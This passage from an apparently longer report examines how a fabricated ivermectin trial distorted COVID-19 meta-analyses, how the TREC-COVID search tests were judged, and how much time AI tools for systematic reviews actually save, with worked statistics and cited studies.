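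$$\frac{\ln(1.0)/0.35^2 + \ln(0.10)/0.5^2}{1/0.35^2 + 1/0.5^2} = \frac{0 - 9.21}{8.16 + 4} = -0.757,$$

which is a risk ratio of $e^{-0.757} = 0.47$. The standard error of the pooled result is $1/\sqrt{12.16} = 0.287$, so the 95% interval is

$$e^{-0.757 \,\pm\, 1.96 \times 0.287} = 0.27 \text{ to } 0.82.$$

The drug seems to halve deaths, and the confidence interval excludes 1. The fabricated trial has only a third of the weight, but it largely determines the pooled result because its claimed effect is so large.

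This calculation uses a fixed-effect model, which assumes that both trials are measuring the same true effect. Many reviewers would use a random-effects model instead. It allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial, estimates the variance of those differences and adds it to the variance of every trial. Here the two results disagree so badly that the extra variance swamps everything else:

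| Trials in the pool | Model | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trial alone | – | 1.00 | 0.50–1.99 |
| With a fabricated trial (0.10, standard error 0.5) | Fixed-effect | 0.47 | 0.27–0.82 |
| The same two trials | Random-effects | 0.33 | 0.03–3.10 |
| Honest trial with a subtler fabrication (0.70, standard error 0.15) | Either | 0.74 | 0.56–0.97 |

The random-effects estimate is even further from the truth, because the two trials now have almost equal weight, but its interval is too wide to be mistaken for proof. In a similar real case, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022), in *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, used a random-effects model to pool three trials of whether the drug prevents infection, including Elgazzar's. The result was not significant even before they removed the suspect trial.

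Reviewers can't count on that protection, as the last row of the table shows. If a forger claims a moderate benefit in a large trial, the result agrees fairly well with the honest one. The random-effects model then adds no extra variance, and the benefit is significant under both models. Elgazzar's trial stood out partly because its effect was so extreme.

No weighting scheme can correct for fabricated data in a meta-analysis, because whoever makes up the data also makes up the variance. *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis (using ivermectin as an example)* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2022) concludes that studies with huge unknown biases must be excluded before pooling.

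### Why faster extraction doesn't help

Even if every tool described so far worked perfectly, a synthesis that included the Elgazzar preprint would give the wrong answer. The search engine would rank the preprint highly because it is about ivermectin and COVID-19, whether or not its findings are true. The screening tool would keep it because it describes a randomised trial in humans. The extraction tool would copy the number of deaths in each group correctly, and a second tool from a different company would extract the same numbers. The pooling formula would then give the trial its proper weight, and the summary would cite it correctly.

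Extraction accuracy measures whether the extracted table matches the paper. Elgazzar's paper did not match the patients in the trial, and a program that reads only the paper has nothing to compare it with. Speed can make this worse, because if a meta-analysis takes an afternoon, a false trial can get into many of them before anyone has checked it closely. About 30 other studies cited Elgazzar's. A reader or language model that finds several meta-analyses in favour of a drug may count them as independent confirmation when they all rely on the same trial.

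Ordinary appraisal can exclude a fabricated trial even when nobody suspects fraud. In January 2021, six months before the Elgazzar trial was withdrawn, South Africa's health department judged it to be at high risk of bias because it left out so much detail. A reviewer who excluded all trials at high risk of bias would have dropped it. This rule would miss a well-written forgery, because the standard tools judge the methods a paper reports, and a forger can invent an excellent randomisation procedure as well as the patients.

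### Checks for data that were never real

Lawrence, Brown, Sheldrick and two colleagues proposed a stricter rule in a letter to *Nature Medicine*, reprinted in Medical Brief's *Ivermectin papers show limitations of ‘inherently unreliable’ summary data*. Under their rule, anyone who pools COVID-19 trials should request and look through the individual patient data, an anonymised file with one row per patient. If the investigators can't or won't supply it, the reviewer should rate the trial at high risk of bias or leave it out. They argue that most of the flaws in the ivermectin trials would have been immediately obvious to anyone with the raw data.

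The Elgazzar trial was discredited quickly once somebody opened its data file, which is the strongest evidence that access to data helps expose unreliable trials. But the case also shows that publishing data isn't enough. The preprint had linked to the file for more than six months, and apparently none of the teams that included the trial in their meta-analyses had opened it.

Others thought that requiring raw patient data was impractical. Bryant said that nobody could reanalyse all of it for a review during a pandemic. A published reply to the letter was titled *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022). The requirement would also exclude many honest trials. Among the 556 early studies that Oikonomidi and colleagues examined, only 19% had a public dataset, and another 33% offered data on request. A review team that insisted on seeing the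 data in the autumn of 2020 might have had to discard most of its evidence, including good trials whose investigators could not yet share data because of privacy rules.

Reviewers can compromise by running simpler checks on every trial and asking for patient data where something looks odd or the answer depends on a single trial. In their prevention review, Hill and colleagues tested whether the groups were too different at the start, whether patients had entered both groups at similar times, and whether each hospital had contributed evenly to both. They also checked for duplicates where they could get patient data. They rated one of the four trials as potentially fraudulent and two as at high risk of bias.

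INSPECT-SR, a tool that Jack Wilkinson of the University of Manchester and many collaborators released in 2025, makes this sort of scrutiny a standard procedure for systematic reviews. Its checks cover notices issued after publication, the conduct and transparency of the trial, the text and figures, and the results. Reviewers use them to judge whether there are serious concerns about a trial's trustworthiness, separately from its risk of bias. Elgazzar's preprint would have raised concerns under almost every heading. Even before Research Square withdrew it, readers could see that the trial was registered only after it had finished, that the introduction was largely copied, and that some of the statistics were impossible.

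Plausibility is worth checking as well. *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics* argues that ivermectin's early results deserved closer scrutiny because the concentrations that had worked in the laboratory were hardly achievable in people. Reviewers should have asked for the data file when they saw a reported 90% fall in deaths from a drug that barely reaches an effective concentration.

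Software could do much of this work. A program can compare a spreadsheet with the tables in a paper, find duplicated rows, test last digits and flag impossible standard deviations in seconds, and a language model can write such a program on request. In 2021, a student, a fraud expert and a doctor working in their spare time did this work. The main obstacles now are getting the data and finding someone with the authority to demand it and to exclude a trial if its investigators refuse to share it.

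### Language models and contaminated literature

A language model can keep repeating a retracted paper's claims even after every copy has been marked as retracted, because it learns from text collected up to a certain date and a later notice doesn't change what it has learned. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful articles, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and the model rated most of the articles highly.

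That was a small model, and retrieval should help, but only if the tool checks for retractions. In September 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported a test of several research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2's ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, without mentioning the retractions. After Consensus added retraction data from several sources, it cited only five in a repeat test. The improvement suggests that much of the problem was missing data rather than weakness in the models, and these tools may well have improved since.

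A tool that cites a review also has to check the studies the review includes, because a meta-analysis can remain in good standing after one of its trials has been discredited. Few readers would do this by hand, but software can do it easily.

Researchers also use language models to write papers. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. Much of this is probably harmless editing, often by scientists whose first language isn't English, so detecting machine-written text would be a poor way to find false results.

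Mass-produced papers are a greater concern. Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted papers that used NHANES, a free US health survey, to link one factor to one disease. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 from January to early October 2024. They suspect that AI tools and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of ready-made papers) are behind the rise. The survey data are real, but testing so many pairs produces false links. If someone tests 100 factors that have nothing to do with a disease, about five will seem linked to it by chance, and those are the ones that become papers. Reviewers who collect these papers will find what looks like growing evidence.

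Anyone who fabricates a trial today has better tools than were available in 2020. Lawrence became suspicious because of copied sentences and clumsy synonyms such as "extreme intense respiratory syndrome". A language model can rewrite an introduction without leaving such traces, and it can write a program that generates data for 600 patients with no duplicates and natural-looking last digits. Checks limited to the paper and its data file will therefore catch fewer forgeries over time.

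Checks that use sources outside the papers should stay useful for longer. Hill and colleagues mention another ivermectin study, which had reported that the drug was 100% effective at preventing infection. One of the hospitals named in it denied having taken part. Journalists also exposed Surgisphere by phoning hospitals. A reviewer can ask an ethics committee whether it approved a trial, or a pharmacy whether it supplied the drug, but must then wait for a reply.

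## Judging the systems while the evidence kept changing

Testing a search engine requires an answer key that lists the documents it should return for each question. The organisers of TREC-COVID had to write theirs while papers were appearing, changing and disappearing. Much of what we know about how well the search tools of 2020 worked depends on that key.

### How TREC-COVID made its answer key

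Judging all 51,103 articles in Round 1 for each of the 30 questions would have required about 1.5 million judgments. The organisers instead used pooling, in which assessors judged only the documents that the competing systems had ranked highest. Pooling relies on the hope that at least one of dozens of different systems will rank any given relevant document near the top.

The Round 1 pool was shallow because there was only time to take the first seven documents per question from one run by each of the 56 teams (Voorhees, Alam and colleagues, 2020, *TREC-COVID*). If the runs had not overlapped, this would have produced 11,760 documents to judge. It produced almost 7,000, which is still a lot by TREC's standards and means that the systems ranked very different documents at the top. The organisers had earlier pooled some documents from three runs of their own, which brought the Round 1 total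 to 8,691 judgments.

By the end of Round 5 there were 69,318 judgments. Roberts and colleagues report that the assessors were 17 indexers from the National Library of Medicine, ten medical students whose hospital placements the pandemic had interrupted, and 40 people with medical or biomedical degrees. The organisers assumed that an assessor could judge 50 articles an hour. At that rate, all the judgments would have taken about 1,400 hours.

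An article was relevant if it answered the question by itself, partially relevant if a reader would have to combine it with something else for a complete answer, and otherwise not relevant. Assessors didn't have to read the whole article, and only one person judged each document, which is normal in this field. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2025) cites a 1998 experiment in which people often disagreed about relevance, but their disagreements hardly affected which systems performed best.

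### The cost of finding something new

Most measures treat a document as irrelevant if nobody has judged it. In an invented case with three systems, the organisers pool the first three papers from each of systems A and B but have no time for C. Assessors find that papers 1, 2 and 4 answer the question and paper 3 does not. Papers 5 and 6 also answer it, but nobody has judged them because only C found them.

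| System | First three results | Precision with the key | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 67% | 67% |
| B | 2, 4, 1 | 100% | 100% |
| C | 5, 1, 6 | 33% | 100% |

C ranks last even though it is as good as B and found two papers that every other system missed. The penalty is largest for a system that works differently from those in the pool, which may be the kind of system researchers want to discover. The measure bpref avoids part of the problem by ignoring unjudged documents, so C would be neither penalised nor credited for papers 5 and 6.

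Voorhees (2020), in *Effect on System Rankings of Further Extending Pools for TREC-COVID Round 1*, rescored the Round 1 runs after assessors had judged more documents. One run rose 33 places on precision in the first five results and 21 places on NDCG@10, but did not move on bpref. Its low position had apparently come from missing relevance judgments. Benham, Moffat and Culpepper, in *Bayesian System Inference On Shallow Pools*, use the same round as an example of a test with high uncertainty, because unjudged documents near the top of a list can undermine statistical comparisons.

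### Removing the answers that systems already had

Teams could train on the judgments from earlier rounds, so the organisers used residual scoring to stop systems from earning credit for known answers. Before scoring any run, they deleted every document already judged for that question in an earlier round, even if the run had not used those judgments. As a result, they could score each run only against that round's new judgments, about 12,000 to 23,000 in the later rounds, and not against the full set from all rounds.

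Residual scoring depends on recognising a document when it comes back, and CORD-19 made this difficult. The May 2020 upheaval in the corpus removed about 600 documents that assessors had already judged. Changes of this sort could spoil the key in different ways:

| What happened to a judged document | Effect if nobody corrects the key |
|---|---|
| It left the corpus | Systems lose marks for failing to return a document that no longer exists |
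| It got a new identifier | A system can earn credit again for an answer it was given earlier |
| Its text changed | The old judgment may be wrong for the new version |

The organisers deleted the missing documents from the key, matched old identifiers to new ones and sent rewritten documents back to assessors. They also gave each version of the key a name that recorded both the release of CORD-19 and the judgments it contained. This work was tedious but necessary, because anyone who uses the judgments from one round with the documents from another will get incorrect scores that look normal.

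### Would more judging have changed the ranking?

The organisers expected the shallow pools to be a serious problem, and they tested how much difference deeper ones would have made. The usual way to compare two rankings of the same systems is Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number whose order is reversed. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

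In *Effect on System Rankings of Extending Pools in TREC-COVID Round 1*, Voorhees (2020) deepened the Round 1 pools from seven documents to 14, which added 5,770 judgments. Tau stayed above 0.95 on all four measures. It was still around 0.95 after further judgments on Round 2 documents, many of which came from feedback systems that may have found different kinds of paper. Roberts and colleagues conclude that many more judgments would probably have raised the scores but hardly changed the systems' ranking.

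This is good evidence about the field as a whole but weaker evidence about any one system. The 143 runs of Round 1 form 10,153 pairs, so about 250 pairs can switch order even with a tau of 0.95. The run that climbed 33 places accounts for at most a few dozen of those switches, so a ranking that was very stable on average would still have badly misled that run's team.

According to Voorhees, when more than a third of the judged documents for a question are relevant, many more relevant ones probably remain unfound. This was true of eight of the 30 questions in Round 1 and, based on the counts that Roberts and colleagues published, 33 of the 50 in the final collection. For the question about cytokine storms (a dangerous overreaction of the immune system), 77% of the judged documents were relevant. The organisers now think their questions were too broad and would use more questions, each narrower,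 next time.

Voorhees and Roberts (2021), in *On the Quality of the TREC_COVID IR Test Collections*, found no apparent problems when they ran existing quality tests on the final collection, and judged it as good as earlier TREC collections. They also admit that nobody can definitively prove a collection's quality. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too Many Relevants*, describe a 2021 web-search test that did produce an unreliable answer key, because the money for judging ran out before assessors had found an adequate sample of the relevant documents.

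Deep pools can keep a test collection reliable for decades. A 1999 TREC collection of news and government documents had pools 100 documents deep, drawn from 71 runs that included several thorough manual searches. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) searched it again with neural models and other systems that had not contributed to the original pools. Assessors judged 3,842 more documents and found only 158 relevant ones. Adding them left the ranking of systems almost unchanged, with a tau above 0.99.

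TREC-COVID's pools were between seven and 20 documents deep, and Esteva and colleagues say the pools missed many relevant documents. A team that tests a new model on the collection today should therefore count the unjudged documents near the top of its results. If the new model returns many more of them than the old one, the comparison isn't reliable until somebody has judged them for relevance.

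### A relevant paper can be wrong

Even a complete and up-to-date key would not have shown which answers were true, which is what a doctor most needs to know. An article counted as relevant if it answered the question, whether or not the answer was correct.

One TREC-COVID topic was hydroxychloroquine. Under the assessors' definition, an article deserves full marks if it answers a question about the drug's effects, whether it reports that the drug saves lives or kills people. The Surgisphere paper therefore deserves full marks too, despite the doubts about its database. A search engine that returned ten badly run studies would get the same perfect NDCG@10 as one that returned ten excellent trials, and the fabricated ivermectin trial would have been a correct result for any question about ivermectin.

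No TREC-COVID score measured whether a paper's findings were correct. Judging more documents, or having a second assessor judge each one, would not have changed that. The organisers did remove a paper from the answer key if its source withdrew it and it then dropped out of CORD-19, but this was the closest the test came to checking correctness, and it was accidental.

This definition of relevance was still sensible. Reviewers want a search to return bad trials as well as good ones, because appraisal comes later and they need to see everything they are rejecting. An assessor with 72 seconds could not have appraised a trial anyway, and in the summer of 2020 nobody knew the right answer to many of the questions. Roughly 88% of the Round 5 leader's first 20 results were relevant, but a reader could easily take that to mean that 88% of those papers can be believed.

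### What happened when people used the tools

A stable ranking also doesn't show that the best system is useful. Different measures even ranked the systems differently. In Round 5, the covidex team's best run came second on NDCG@20 but had the lowest bpref of the five leading teams. How much weight each measure deserves depends on what the user is trying to do, and finding that out takes a user study. Roberts and colleagues say one was needed, but the people best suited to take part were busy with COVID-19 research and medicine.

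In one of the small studies that did take place, *A User-Centered Evaluation of a COVID-19 Intelligent Query System (COVID-IQS)*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested a search engine built from their own TREC-COVID entries. Between November 2020 and February 2021, 12 people at the University of Cincinnati, mostly medical researchers, each chose a COVID-19 topic, searched PubMed and then tried three searches in the new system. Afterwards they filled in a standard usability questionnaire, on which 68 out of 100 is about average.

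The mean score was 69, but almost nobody scored near it. Nine participants averaged 80 and the other three averaged 37. Wu and colleagues think the three were acting more like managers, who wanted to find influential papers and possible collaborators quickly and would leave detailed searching to others. This is only a plausible guess, because it is based on three people.

Some of the complaints were about things that no ranking measure covers. Participants wanted to sort their saved papers into groups and add notes, which they couldn't do. The system picked out key sentences from each abstract, but the sentences didn't follow logically from one another, so the designers decided to highlight them within the full abstract instead. Some users wanted mainstream articles and others wanted new ideas, so they needed different settings for preprints. The study reports how people felt about the system,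 but not whether they found more of the papers they needed than with PubMed, or whether the search changed any decision.

Human evaluations are hard to compare. Adil, Lhazmir and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19-Related Scientific Literature Exploration*, point out that an experienced researcher may trust a long passage as an answer while a novice wants a short one, so two groups of testers can reach opposite verdicts on the same tool. Automatic tests are easier to repeat, but most teams tested one task at a time and ignored the rest of the application. Adil and colleagues wanted to compare the systems numerically but gave up, partly because papers reported different results for the same system, Covidex, and partly because some teams had not published enough detail.

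### Scoring summaries

Summaries are harder to score than search results because there are many good ways to write one. The usual measure has been ROUGE, which counts the words or short phrases that a summary shares with a reference written by a person. The simplest version is

$$\text{ROUGE-1 recall} = \frac{\text{words of the reference that also appear in the summary}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

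Suppose the reference summary is "The drug did not reduce deaths". The summary "The drug did reduce deaths" contains five of the six words, so its ROUGE score is 0.83. "Mortality was similar in both groups" is correct but scores zero. Soboroff notes that ROUGE worked well when programs copied sentences from their sources, and less well once programs began generating their own wording.

In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Judgments*, Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) compared a range of such automatic scores with people's assessments of machine-written summaries of medical studies. The scores missed aspects of quality that the human judges had picked up, and in many cases they tended to rank the systems in the opposite order. A developer who chose the system with the highest score could therefore have ended up with one that readers considered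 worse.

One replacement, BERTScore, compares words by their vectors instead of their spelling, so "deaths" and "mortality" count as similar. It still measures resemblance to a reference, and a missing "not" changes the score very little. More demanding methods check content directly, either by comparing the direction of the effect, as DeYoung and colleagues did, or by counting how many separate facts a summary covers, although people have traditionally had to match those facts to the text.

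The fastest-growing replacement is another language model that grades the output. Soboroff objects to this for relevance judgments, and the argument applies to summaries too. The answer key limits how well a system can score, whoever writes it. If a retrieval system finds a relevant paper and the grading model wrongly rejects it, the system loses marks for a correct result. All such tests measure agreement with the key, "not with respect to the universe", as Soboroff puts it. If the grading model were the better judge of relevance, one could use it as the search engine instead.

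There is also a serious case for using language models as graders. Soboroff cites work on a major commercial search engine in which a language model's labels were more accurate than those of any outside labeller, and far cheaper. Human assessors also set a ceiling on the performance that can be measured, and the models have improved a great deal since Soboroff first argued against using them this way in 2024. The remaining worry is that a model may mark its own errors as correct when it grades systems built on the same model or a close relative, whereas human disagreements may largely cancel out when many systems are compared. Soboroff allows that a grader can be useful if it has information that the systems under test lack. A model that grades a summary against a table of trial results that people have already checked would meet that condition.

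### When the human answer is wrong

Tests of screening and extraction tools usually treat a finished human review as the correct answer, but human reviews also contain mistakes. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract for systematic reviews contain an error.

Suppose a program extracts 95% of items correctly and the people who wrote the key got 85% right. If their errors are independent and never coincide, the two will agree on

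$$0.95 \times 0.85 = 0.81$$

of the items. The program appears to be wrong 19% of the time when it is really wrong 5% of the time, and it is three times as reliable as the key. Even a perfect program could score no more than 85%.

Developers can take this excuse too far. Most of the human errors were minor, such as rounding, and a tester can allow for those. An error rate of 15% also can't explain the neuroimaging benchmark, where four models matched only about half of the answers that experts had agreed on beforehand. When answers differ, testers should check the paper. If a third person settles each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the machine, the test gives error rates for both the machine and the human. That person should also check a sample of the matching answers, in case both made the same mistake.

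In AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), Lizheng Shi of Tulane University argues that the standard should include the credibility and transparency of the process as well as its results, since people already tolerate some error in wholly human reviews. Documenting the process helps others trace mistakes and makes it possible to measure the error rate. But someone still has to measure it, because a team can document every step of a method that loses a third of the studies.

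Cochrane's CESAR project is an attempt to evaluate AI tools for reviews continuously. Its design comes from a kind of drug trial in which several treatments share one control group, and investigators can add or drop treatments without starting again. This suits a field in which a model may be out of date by the time a conventional evaluation is published. It also addresses a complaint from reviewers. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool but many had abandoned one. The biggest barrier was not knowing how well the tools performed.

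### Tests that the models have already seen

Test answers become less useful once the systems being tested have learned from them. TREC-COVID's organisers could deal with this because they had released the relevance judgments and knew exactly which documents to remove. But people testing a commercial language model in 2026 seldom know what was in its training data.

The organisers published a version of their test, TREC-COVID Chronological, that replays the five rounds to show how a system performs at different stages of a pandemic. Even if the labels were hidden to prevent memorisation, current models could no longer take this test as intended, because their training data covers the rest of the pandemic.

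A good result on old material is hard to interpret, because a tester can't tell how much came from skill and how much from memory. Newer material avoids this problem, but each generation of models then needs a new test with new human judgments.

The same doubt applies to using language models as judges. Researchers often justify this by showing that a model's labels agree with those of human assessors on an old TREC collection, but those human labels may also have been in the model's training data.

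## How much time was saved, and what still held research back

A tool can score well on a test without anyone using it or finishing a review sooner because of it. There is much less evidence on use and time saved than on accuracy.

### Which tools people used

Some of the best evidence comes from reviewers' accounts of their own methods. The COVID-NMA initiative kept a living review of randomised COVID-19 trials, updated weekly. Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, describe how its team searched L·OVE and the Cochrane register, not CORD-19, for drug trials up to May 2021. Two people independently screened 47,061 records in Rayyan, a web application built for screening, and the team ended up with 251 trial reports. Another program suggested journal articles that might match each preprint, and a reviewer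 checked them.

*Drug treatments for covid-19* (Siemieniuk, Bartoszko and colleagues, 2020), the living review behind the World Health Organization's treatment guideline, used machine learning more directly. Its team ran a large database of COVID-19 papers through a classifier that picks out randomised trials, and people screened the papers that remained. Both teams relied on collections that other people maintained and on software for sorting records, but neither needed a machine to answer questions or write summaries.

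Most of the systems built in 2020 seem to have no published usage figures. Wang and Lo described what 39 systems could do, but not how many people used them. Lo and colleagues reported more than 200,000 downloads of CORD-19 in its first months, but a download is more likely to come from a developer than from a doctor. Some clinicians may well have used the search engines without any record of it, since a doctor who finds a trial through Covidex and changes a prescription leaves no trace of that in the literature.

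The survey that Tahmasebi and colleagues cite is the closest thing to general usage data. It covered 253 people who produce systematic reviews, guidelines or health technology assessments. They used automation mostly for screening, and most said it saved them time, though many had abandoned a tool. The answers are self-reported, and the survey was not specifically about COVID-19 tools.

### A full review in 12 days

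The best-documented case of a fast review predates the pandemic by a few weeks. *A full systematic review was completed in 2 weeks using automation tools* (Clark, Glasziou and colleagues, 2020) examined whether drinking more fluid prevents repeated urinary tract infections. Two clinician-researchers, an information specialist and an epidemiologist went from designing the search to submitting the manuscript in 12 days. The work took 61 person-hours, or 71 by the time the journal accepted the paper. The average for a conventional review is 881 person-hours, according to the GRADE Working Group's *Need for Speed* (2020).

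Their software was fairly modest. One program counted words to suggest search terms, another gave the screeners keyboard shortcuts, and a third, RobotReviewer, found passages relevant to a trial's risk of bias. These tools alone probably didn't remove more than 90% of the work. The review was also quite small, with 1,381 records to screen and eight studies to include, and the team was very experienced. No second team did the same review by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the saving came from the software.

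The team had also set aside time to work only on the review. They met every day and settled disagreements about screening immediately, while they still remembered the papers. This way of working may explain most of the gain in calendar time. Abogunrin, in a talk published by the German health-assessment institute IQWiG, cites an average of 66 weeks and 881 person-hours per review, which works out at only 13 hours a week for the entire team. Four people working 35 hours a week could do this work in just over six weeks without new software, provided that it divided evenly and nobody had to wait for anyone else.

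Some of the 66 weeks may be spent waiting for journals, which a review team can't control. But much of the delay in a conventional review probably comes from reviewers having other jobs. In an emergency, a health ministry might save more time by releasing four reviewers from their other duties than by buying them a better screening tool.

### Why speeding up one step saves little

If step $i$ takes a share $s_i$ of the labour in a review, and a tool cuts the labour of that step by a fraction $c_i$, the saving on the whole review is

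$$\text{saving} = \sum_i s_i c_i.$$

Suppose screening takes 20% of the labour. Cochrane's classifier, which cut screening by 24%, would then save $0.20 \times 0.24 = 0.048$, or about 5% of the whole. On a review of 881 hours that is 42 hours, roughly one person's working week. Here is what some other improvements would do:

| Improvement | Share of the labour | Cut in that step | Saving on the whole review |
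|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane's classifier | 20% (assumed) | 24% | 5% |
| A perfect screening tool that needs no checking | 20% (assumed) | 100% | 20% |
| Perfect extraction in Clark and colleagues' review | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| Screening and extraction both cut by 90% | 50% (assumed) | 90% | 45% |

Data extraction was the longest task in the two-week review, at 461 minutes. A tool that sped up only one task could therefore have saved the team at most 13% of its time. Writing up, screening and judging the risk of bias also took substantial time, so large savings require speeding up several tasks.

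Checking reduces the saving further. If a model extracts data in a tenth of the time but a reviewer then needs half the original time to verify the numbers, the time saved falls from 90% to 40%. A shared service can save more overall. Cochrane's classifier worked on a register that many review teams used, so one project's screening could spare other teams the same work.

### Language models and the whole review

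The most ambitious claim about speed concerns otto-SR, a system built on large language models. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested it on screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment, and compared it with graduate-level researchers on the first two tasks. In this table, specificity is the share of ineligible records that a screener rejects.

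| Task | Material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% recall, 97.9% specificity | 81.7% recall, 98.1% specificity |
| Extraction | 4,495 data items from 7 reviews | 93.1% correct | 79.7% correct |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | Agreement of 0.74–0.98, depending on the checklist | No comparison |

For extraction and risk of bias, the team had people settle disagreements with the published reviews without knowing which answer came from where.

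The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update a whole issue of Cochrane reviews. It processed 146,276 records for 12 reviews and wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra ones may have been published later. After two people checked its output, the new meta-analyses made the result statistically significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one, corrections that matter more than the time saved if they hold up.

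Cao reported in a conference abstract of May 2026 that the work took two days and would have taken people about 12 work-years. The second figure looks too high, because twelve reviews at 881 to 1,100 hours each come to roughly six to eight work-years (the higher estimate comes from *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes another automated system). Those hours also include choosing the question, writing the protocol and writing up the results, which Cochrane's authors had already done for otto-SR.

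Justin Clark, who led the two-week review, similarly objected in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (2025), a news report in *Nature*, that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review". Cao and colleagues have since added the test on risk of bias, which answers part of this objection. Their revised abstract is also more modest, presenting a way to automate three laborious tasks instead of the original's end-to-end workflow "from initial search to analysis".

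The tool's recall of 96.7% is far better than most of the language-model results for screening, but still below the 99% that Cochrane requires. The five reviews in the screening test were already published, so the models may have seen the answers in training, and the scores may not carry over to new reviews. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the team had not released the tool to the public as of 2026, according to the UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. The same page lists GPT-4.1 and o3-mini as the tool's models. Both are now old, so a system built today might do better.

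Newer systems cover more of the steps. *LUMEN* (2026) goes from the search strategy to a draft manuscript and includes appraisal. *meta-pipe* has ten stages and requires human involvement at five points. Neither has yet been shown to produce correct reviews. *LUMEN* mainly measures costs, and *meta-pipe* is explicitly presented as a system description, with validation to follow. *meta-pipe* also cites a survey of 37 earlier studies in which language models covered 10 of 13 review steps, all except developing the protocol, judging how certain the evidence is, and interpreting it.

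Search also remains a weak point. *PARIS* (2026) summarises a test of TrialMind, a system whose searches found 71–83% of the studies in 100 published reviews, so even at its best it missed about 17%. The human-written searches in that test found only 14–23%, too few to have resembled a librarian's search for a Cochrane review.

### Faster in tests, slower at Cochrane

The time savings measured in ordinary use are much smaller. In *AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review*, Leak-Smith compares a rapid review that used generative AI with one that did not. The AI-assisted version took 23% less time, but readers found it less fluent and it needed more revisions.

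Rupa Sarkar, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, writes in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* (2026) that in Cochrane's trials so far, each review has taken longer with screening and extraction tools than it would have by hand. Both the tools and their users needed long training before the results were reliable, and people had to verify the output.

This is compatible with the results for otto-SR, because its developers ran their own system on reviews whose questions and criteria were already settled, whereas Cochrane's teams were learning somebody else's software. Training should take less time after a team's first few reviews, and the tools are improving quickly. Verification will remain time-consuming for as long as nobody knows which outputs are safe to leave unchecked. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) finds that published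 reports of good performance rarely come with safeguards a reader can verify. Abogunrin quotes a 2025 paper stating that nobody had yet quantified how much money automation saves in evidence synthesis.

### CESAR and the RAISE guidance

CESAR, Cochrane's study of AI tools, should provide better numbers. Cochrane received 48 submissions from developers in late 2025 and chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with five more in reserve. Review teams will use the two chosen tools on 10 to 15 Cochrane review updates, according to slides published by the National Academies. The investigators assign the tools at random and compare conventional, semi-automated and fully automated work.

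The study covers screening titles and abstracts, screening full papers, and extracting data. The measures in its protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, include accuracy, time on task, usability, whether a tool gives the same answer twice, and how much its errors matter. Measuring the importance of errors is especially useful because a missed letter to the editor and a missed trial of 4,000 patients count equally towards recall.

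Cochrane aimed to have results in the latter part of 2026, but none seem to have appeared by early December. The results will apply most directly to review updates, where the protocol and criteria already exist. Ten to 15 reviews may also contain too few new studies to show whether a tool occasionally misses an important one.

Sarkar points out that private companies developed most of the available tools, and that outsiders often cannot check whether a tool favours trials that suit a particular drug company. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’*, a Cochrane journal invited the developers of Nested Knowledge to write about their software, published the article, and retracted it a few months later over conflicts of interest. The developers had declared their shares in the company when they submitted the article.

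Until CESAR reports, reviewers have the RAISE guidance (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), which Cochrane and three other major evidence synthesis organisations backed in a joint statement in November 2025. Under that statement, reviewers may use AI if they can justify it and show that it doesn't undermine the synthesis (Flemyng et al., 2025). They must declare any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgment, such as whether a study is eligible or how biased it is.

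More detailed guidance followed in March 2026, sorting uses of AI by how much checking they need. For example, reviewers may use a search agent such as Elicit to get a sense of the literature, but not for the formal search. They may have a language model draft a protocol if a person checks the whole draft. In general, Cochrane tells reviewers who use tools based on language models either to verify the output or to test the tool within their own review.

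That is sensible advice, but following it uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save, because a team that tests a screening model on its own review must first screen many records by hand. Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist in systematic reviews, makes a different complaint in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*: the recommendations tell people what to do "without telling them how to do it".

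### Too few trials worth finding

In April 2020, research on COVID-19 treatments mainly lacked good trials. Even a perfect tool that could review the entire literature in an afternoon would have reported, for nearly every drug, that nobody knew whether it worked.

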